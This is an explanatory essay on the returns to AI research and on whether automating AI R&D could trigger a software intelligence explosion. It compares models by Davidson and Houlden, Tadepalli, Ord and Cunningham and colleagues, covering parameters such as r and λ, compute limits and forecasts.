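Increasing scale can also look like algorithmic progress when researchers have discovered nothing. Suppose a company uses the same advanced transformer design every year and simply trains larger models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its algorithmic efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the advantage of transformers grows with scale, but would not grow at all when measured against a standard transformer. An analyst who used the LSTM as the baseline would credit researchers with gains that came entirely from using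 more computing power.

These figures depend on a very long extrapolation, since the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. A small error in the trend for LSTMs would greatly change the total. Gundlach and colleagues did not study improvements made after the main training run.

Past discoveries may have depended on scale because researchers were looking for methods that work best in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies with rapidly growing supplies of chips had little reason to search for methods that work best in small ones. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might look for such methods instead, as some academic laboratories already do. Estimates based on past discoveries would then be too low for what researchers could achieve with fixed hardware.

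Discovering an improvement may also take much less computing power than getting its full benefit. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with no more than eight H100 chips. The inventors of the transformer trained all the models in their paper on a single machine with eight older chips, which was enough to show that the design was promising.

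Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, so his figures leave out failed attempts and most later tests on large models. The number of calculations used to develop an innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the price of computing fell. But researchers tend to use the chips they have, so this growth doesn't prove that they needed that many calculations.

### Getting more from the same chips

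Forethought argues that the number of experiments matters more than the amount of computing power, and that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. Extra researchers would then partly relieve the shortage of experiments by discovering better algorithms.

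Better algorithms help less if researchers need near-frontier experiments, because the algorithms improve experiments and the largest models by the same proportion. Forethought replies that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. At those rates, the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run would fall by about a quarter each year.

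That is good evidence that researchers and computing power are not strict complements, but Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken it. If larger training runs made progress in algorithms look faster than it was, a shortage of near-frontier experiments could have slowed discovery without showing up in the usual estimates.

Small experiments can often stand in for large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments one thousandth the size of the largest training run, they can run 1,000 of them with the computing power that run would use. But small experiments sometimes mislead researchers. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI used fairly small models to estimate how developers should divide computing power between model size and training data. They recommended too little data, and a DeepMind study corrected the advice in 2022. This correction produced the 3.7-fold gain in Gundlach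 and colleagues' estimate.

Better researchers can also choose more informative experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times. The survey is small, and it concerns the quality of researchers rather than their number. Extra researchers of ordinary ability might still help by reducing waste. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs, partly because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

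Forethought concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. For those values in the table above, ten times as many researchers would produce 2.8 to 3.2 times as much effort, so a shortage of computing power would not stop a moderately larger workforce from being useful. With 1,000 times as many researchers, effort would be 10 to 32 times as large. Forethought bases its estimate of σ partly on its view that a ceiling below ten times the current speed is implausible, and a sceptic could disagree with that view.

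### What a randomised trial would settle

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and experimental compute to research teams, so that the most promising projects don't get the most of both.

A simple trial would have four groups: ordinary teams, teams with twice the researchers, teams with twice the computing power, and teams with both doubled. Suppose doubling researchers makes progress 15% faster and doubling computing power makes it 32% faster. If σ is 1, the gains multiply, and doubling both makes progress 52% faster (1.15 × 1.32). A larger combined gain would indicate that researchers and computing power are complements, and a smaller one that they are substitutes. The combined gain would also give λ for these teams, which is 0.6 in this example because 2^0.6 is 1.52.

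A fifth group of teams could have the usual amount of computing power but a limit on the size of each experiment. If they found improvements as good as those from teams without the limit, near-frontier experiments would matter little, and Whitfill and Wu's more optimistic version would be more believable. The company would have to test the improvements in large training runs, since some gains are hard to see in small models.

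A trial that doubled the size of a few teams in one company would be expensive, and it would reveal little about the effect of a thousandfold increase in researchers. It also couldn't show how much rival companies duplicate one another's work.

Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cutting the cost by using AI agents instead of people, although agents may design experiments differently from human researchers. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

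## What the returns imply for the speed of AI progress once AI does the research

When people do the research, a technology can't enlarge its own research workforce. Better computer chips help engineers design the next generation, but they don't create more engineers. AI could be an exception if it can do AI research. Software that needs half the computing power would then let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers could improve the software again. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion", but he did not allow for diminishing returns. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, even a growing workforce of AI researchers could make ever slower progress.

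### From automated research to accelerating progress

Most recent work concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software, without more chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's argument for one, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, has three premises.

The first is that AI systems will become able to do everything AI researchers do. A company could then gain an enormous workforce almost at once, because training a leading model takes far more computing power than running it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train such a model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. At first, though, each copy might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand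 experts.

The second premise is that better software increases research effort by making AI researchers cheaper to run, faster or more capable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which AI systems expand the effective research workforce and that workforce builds better AI systems.

The third premise is that r, the cumulative returns to research, is above 1, so that the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in which progress consists of writing papers and each AI researcher writes one a month. The first doubling of the software's efficiency takes two papers, so one researcher needs two months. Two researchers can then run on the same chips. If the second doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need 4.5 months.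 Progress slows down because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

Now suppose that the second doubling takes only 3 papers and the third 4.5. The doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month, so progress speeds up even though each doubling is still harder than the one before. If this pattern continued, all future doublings would happen within the first eight months. Software must have some physical limit, so efficiency would not become infinite, but progress could be extremely fast before reaching that limit.

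In the first version, each doubling of efficiency triples the total work done so far, so r is ln 2 / ln 3, or 0.63. In the second version, each doubling multiplies the total work by 1.5, so r is ln 2 / ln 1.5, or 1.7.

### What r and λ decide

The idea production function gives the general rule. On fixed chips, the number of AI researchers is proportional to efficiency, A, so A can take the place of research effort:

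growth rate of A = α · A^λ · A^(−β) = α · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends only on r, but for a given r, λ determines how sharply. If r is 3, each doubling takes 0.63 times as long as the last when λ is 1 (so β is 1/3), and 0.79 times as long when λ is 0.5 (so β is 1/6).

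The table applies the rule to a first doubling that takes 30 days.

| r | λ | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling | Doublings completed in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 35% longer | 98 days | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 16% longer | 54 days | 7 |
| 1 | any | the same | 30 days | 12 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 11% shorter | 19 days | no limit after day 275 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 6% shorter | 24 days | 19 |
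| 3 | 1 | 37% shorter | 5 days | no limit after day 81 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 21% shorter | 12 days | no limit after day 145 |

Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Five doublings in the first year would make software 32 times as efficient, whereas algorithmic efficiency has recently grown about threefold a year. With r at 0.7 and λ at 1, the second year would bring only two more doublings. But AI would have been good enough to replace researchers at the start, and by then it would be much better.

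A low λ makes both acceleration and slowdown more gradual. It also reduces the initial jump in speed, so the first doubling would probably take longer than the 30 days assumed in the table.

### How long each round takes

The equation treats progress as continuous, but a company may have to train a new model before it can benefit from an improvement, and training the largest models can take months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the time one round of the loop takes the generation time. If this time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into a year, so efficiency can't become infinite in finite time, however large the gain from each round.

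Progress could still be faster than exponential. Suppose each round takes a month and the successive gains are 2-fold, 4-fold, 8-fold and so on. After six months, efficiency would be about two million times its starting level. If each round instead brought the same percentage gain, growth would be exponential.

Eth and Davidson expect companies to shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could cut training time to a third and still train a model with ten times the effective computing power. It could also make some improvements without retraining, such as giving a model better tools. Ord doubts that this can continue indefinitely, because the fastest improvement loops change only a small part of an AI system and would soon stop producing gains. Ord finds it plausible that the growth rate would climb as AI takes over research, settle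 at a high but constant level once the time between AI generations stops falling, and decline as AI approaches some upper limit.

If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the simplest equations would imply that it was heading towards infinity. Ord shows that the same figures also fit a much milder curve, so we can't tell from a few months of rising growth rates which path AI is on.

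### The size of the first jump

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate how much progress a software intelligence explosion would bring. They start from the scenario in Forethought's interviews, in which 30 copies that each think 30 times as fast replace each researcher, and they hold computing power fixed.

One of their methods for estimating the initial speed-up uses the idea production function, with λ at 0.6 and labour contributing half of research effort. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast (30^(0.5 × 0.6)). Thinking 30 times as fast doesn't cause crowding, so it speeds up progress by a further factor of 5.5 (30^0.5). Together they make software progress 15 times as fast. The speed-up would be 30 with λ at 1, and about 8 with λ at 0.2, the average of economists' published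 estimates.

Other methods gave a wide range of answers. When asked directly, the five AI company employees whom Forethought interviewed expected AI progress to become 5 times as fast on average. When they estimated each source of improvement separately, their answers implied an average of 14 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 times as fast for software progress, with a median of 8, partly because less capable AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

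After the jump, the pace depends on r, which they put between 0.4 and 3.6 with a median of 1.2. They assume r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit of what software can achieve. They guess this limit is between a million and 10^16 times the efficiency of the first fully automated researchers. They base the lower part of that range on a comparison of AI training with human learning, which seems to need about 10,000 times less computation, and the rest on guesses about how far human learning could be improved.

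In their simulations, AI had a 57% chance of making at least three years of progress, at the recent pace, within one year, and an 18% chance of making ten. They round these to about 60% and 20% and warn readers not to trust the exact numbers.

The results seem to depend more on the initial speed-up than on later acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has produced half of recent AI progress, so with computing power fixed, software would have to advance six times as fast as before to fit three years of progress into one. Their range for the initial speed-up gives a 60% chance that it exceeds 6. Fitting ten years of progress into one would take a 20-fold speed-up, which has a 17% chance. These probabilities are almost the same as the final results, as if progress neither sped up nor slowed down after the initial speed-up. With their median values, each doubling at first takes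 only about 3% less time than the one before, and r falls below 1 after software has gone a sixth of the way to its limit.

So for the first year, λ may matter as much as whether r is slightly above 1. Davidson and Houlden reached similar conclusions in a version where companies retrain their models from scratch and training runs get shorter.

### The strength of the loop today

AI still does only part of AI research, so doubling the efficiency of software doesn't double research effort. If effort grows in proportion to A^f, where f measures the strength of the feedback, each doubling takes 2^(β−λf) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates on its own if

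r · f > 1

Eth and Davidson's condition is the special case in which AI does all the research and f is 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether current AI meets the general condition.

They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Raising the score by one point takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. Since they estimate that r is 1, research effort must rise at least as fast as efficiency to sustain growth. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%.

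The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold productivity gain, which comes to 9% for each of those 16 points, so f is about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress has not yet become self-sustaining.

Even 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues doubt the fourfold figure. The calculation also assumes that making people more productive raises total research effort by the same factor. If people's work accounts for only a third of that effort, as some companies' spending suggests, making them four times as productive would raise the total 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

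But an average since early 2025 could also hide a rapid recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising as AI takes on more of the research. The conclusion also depends on their estimate of r. If algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as one of their sources suggests, r is 2.1 and r · f is about 1.2.

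### More copies or better researchers

Karthik Tadepalli argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that weak researchers, however many there are, can't always replace a strong one. Counting AI researchers as interchangeable units implies that they can. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

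Tadepalli divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress: efficiency, which is how much AI achieves per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, and capability, which is the share of tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks faster and faster, but research still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to research are above 1 for both.

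The logarithm of AI systems' efficiency has recently grown by 0.92 a year, and that of the research workforce by 0.86. Efficiency returns are therefore 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If efficiency had grown 7% more slowly, the returns would be below 1.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. The mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests implies that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work that only people could do. The resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate depends on real AI research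 having a similar mix of task lengths.

Both returns were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this is the share of draws from a range of inputs chosen to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, so the number and speed of AI researchers seem more likely to hold progress back than the range of tasks they can do.

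Better researchers could also make progress faster than these models imply. Tadepalli's model does not separately account for AI that chooses research directions better than any person. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, expects such judgement to speed up progress a great deal. According to Davidson and Houlden, its forecasters estimated that AI matching the best human programmers would make progress 5 times as fast, and AI matching the best human researchers 417 times as fast. The forecasters relied less on estimates of r and more on how long people would take to develop superhuman AI without AI's help. Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the forecasters' median.

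Ord similarly regards models based on efficiency as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent. But nobody has a good equation for that. Researchers don't agree on a scale for intelligence, and the same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another.

### Loops through chips, companies and the economy

Even if returns in software are weak, progress could accelerate if AI also improves other technologies that AI research uses. Davidson's 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, looks beyond software to include research on chips, rising spending on computing and AI that automates only some tasks. Later models mostly consider software alone because it can change faster.

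*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. Progress then accelerates if the two values of r add up to more than 1. If r were 0.7 for software, software progress would slow down on its own, but an r of 0.5 for chips would raise the total to 1.2, enough for progress to accelerate. Eth and Davidson report that the historical value of r for AI chips is about 5, though they suspect this is too high.

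The chip loop is slow because companies have to design new chips, build factories and manufacture the chips before AI researchers can use them. Ord notes that replacing the most advanced chipmaking equipment can take decades. When Davidson, Halperin and colleagues modeled full automation of software research and 5% automation of research in other sectors, simulated output became infinite within six years. That would be extraordinary for an economy, but it would leave much more time to react than an explosion that takes months.

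Companies can also speed up one another's research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that shared improvements can make progress self-amplifying across a field even when it isn't self-amplifying within any one company. For example, a company whose own improvements provide only 60% of the feedback needed for acceleration might get another 60% from rivals' published methods. This feedback weakens if companies keep more of their methods secret.

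### Why similar estimates lead to different verdicts

| Model | How much AI research AI does | Returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | All of it | r = 1.2 (range 0.4–3.6) | About a 60% chance of three years' progress within one |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | All software research, plus 5% of research in other sectors | Loops across sectors add to one another | Infinite output within six years |
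| Cunningham and colleagues | Part of it, as in 2025–26 | r = 1; 9% more effort per index point | Below the 15% needed |
| Tadepalli | A growing share, but never all | Efficiency 1.07, capability 3.45 | Acceleration in 49% of simulations |

Some of these results are compatible because they answer different questions. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress is self-sustaining now, while Davidson and Houlden ask what would happen after AI takes over all the research. Progress could become self-sustaining at that point even if it isn't now.

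The three central estimates of r, at 1.0, 1.07 and 1.2, also differ much less than the conclusions drawn from them. They lie near the line between slowdown and acceleration, so a small change in the data can change which one an estimate implies. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the simulations produce an explosion. Progress accelerated in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

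The estimates' agreement near 1 is less reassuring than it looks, because they involve large adjustments that partly cancel. Davidson and Houlden start from the computer vision estimate of 1.4. They double it because more efficient training also makes AI more capable, then add 45% for improvements made after training, which brings r to about 4. They then reduce it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for methods that suit ever larger computers, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen before AI automates the research.

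Any of these steps could change the conclusion. The doubling, for example, is a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The final r would be about 1.0 with the first figure and 1.5 with the second. The allowance for experimental compute matters even more. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter, partly because companies' supply of near-frontier experiments hasn't been growing. If they had divided r by three, as computing's share of some companies' research spending suggests, the final r would be about 0.5. Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of the model.

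All these calculations also assume that more AI researchers always help, at least a little. If only a limited number can usefully work in parallel, progress might not keep accelerating even if r is above 1.

### Gains that stay narrow

AI might speed up only some parts of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that depends on two processes, each using half of its computing power. If AI researchers make one process ten times as efficient, the whole system needs 55% as much computing power as before. Making that process 100 times as efficient lowers the figure only to 50.5%. The system's overall efficiency can never double unless somebody improves the other process, so progress would speed up only temporarily.

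Gains are most likely in work that a computer can check with little computation, such as making a program run faster. Testing a new design for a large model takes far more. Some improvements also have clear limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

Even if algorithmic efficiency kept improving at a faster rate, AI might not get much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the economy. AI could become superhuman at optimising code while remaining mediocre at jobs for which companies lack good training data. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers, and that even unlimited computing power might not be enough for problems without them.

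Some measures of ability could go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. If AI stopped making mistakes on a fixed set of tasks, the average time between its failures would become infinite, but it would only have reached 100% reliability on those tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, but they accept that a narrow one could lead to a broad one. For instance, AI systems that are very good at optimisation might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce.

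### What forecasters expect

Forecasts differ partly because people are predicting different events. In August 2025 METR asked a panel whether growth in effective computing power, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Experts gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 at 60%. Clark's forecast is about automation, and progress would keep accelerating afterwards only if the returns were high enough.

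Evidence about automation has grown stronger since METR's survey. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of how well people and Claude choose what to try next in research, which is one of the skills that sceptics expected AI to lack. Models from 2025 did better than the human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

Forecasters also disagree about how fast an explosion would be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that AI could plausibly go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks. Davidson and Houlden, who had recent machine learning data to work from, are more conservative.

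In 2025 Ege Erdil, lead author of *Estimating Idea Production*, and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software explosion could make algorithms more than about ten times as efficient before it stalled. Davidson and Houlden expect it to continue through at least several tenfold improvements. A tenfold gain equals about two years of algorithmic progress at the recent rate of threefold a year, and a thousandfold gain equals about six.
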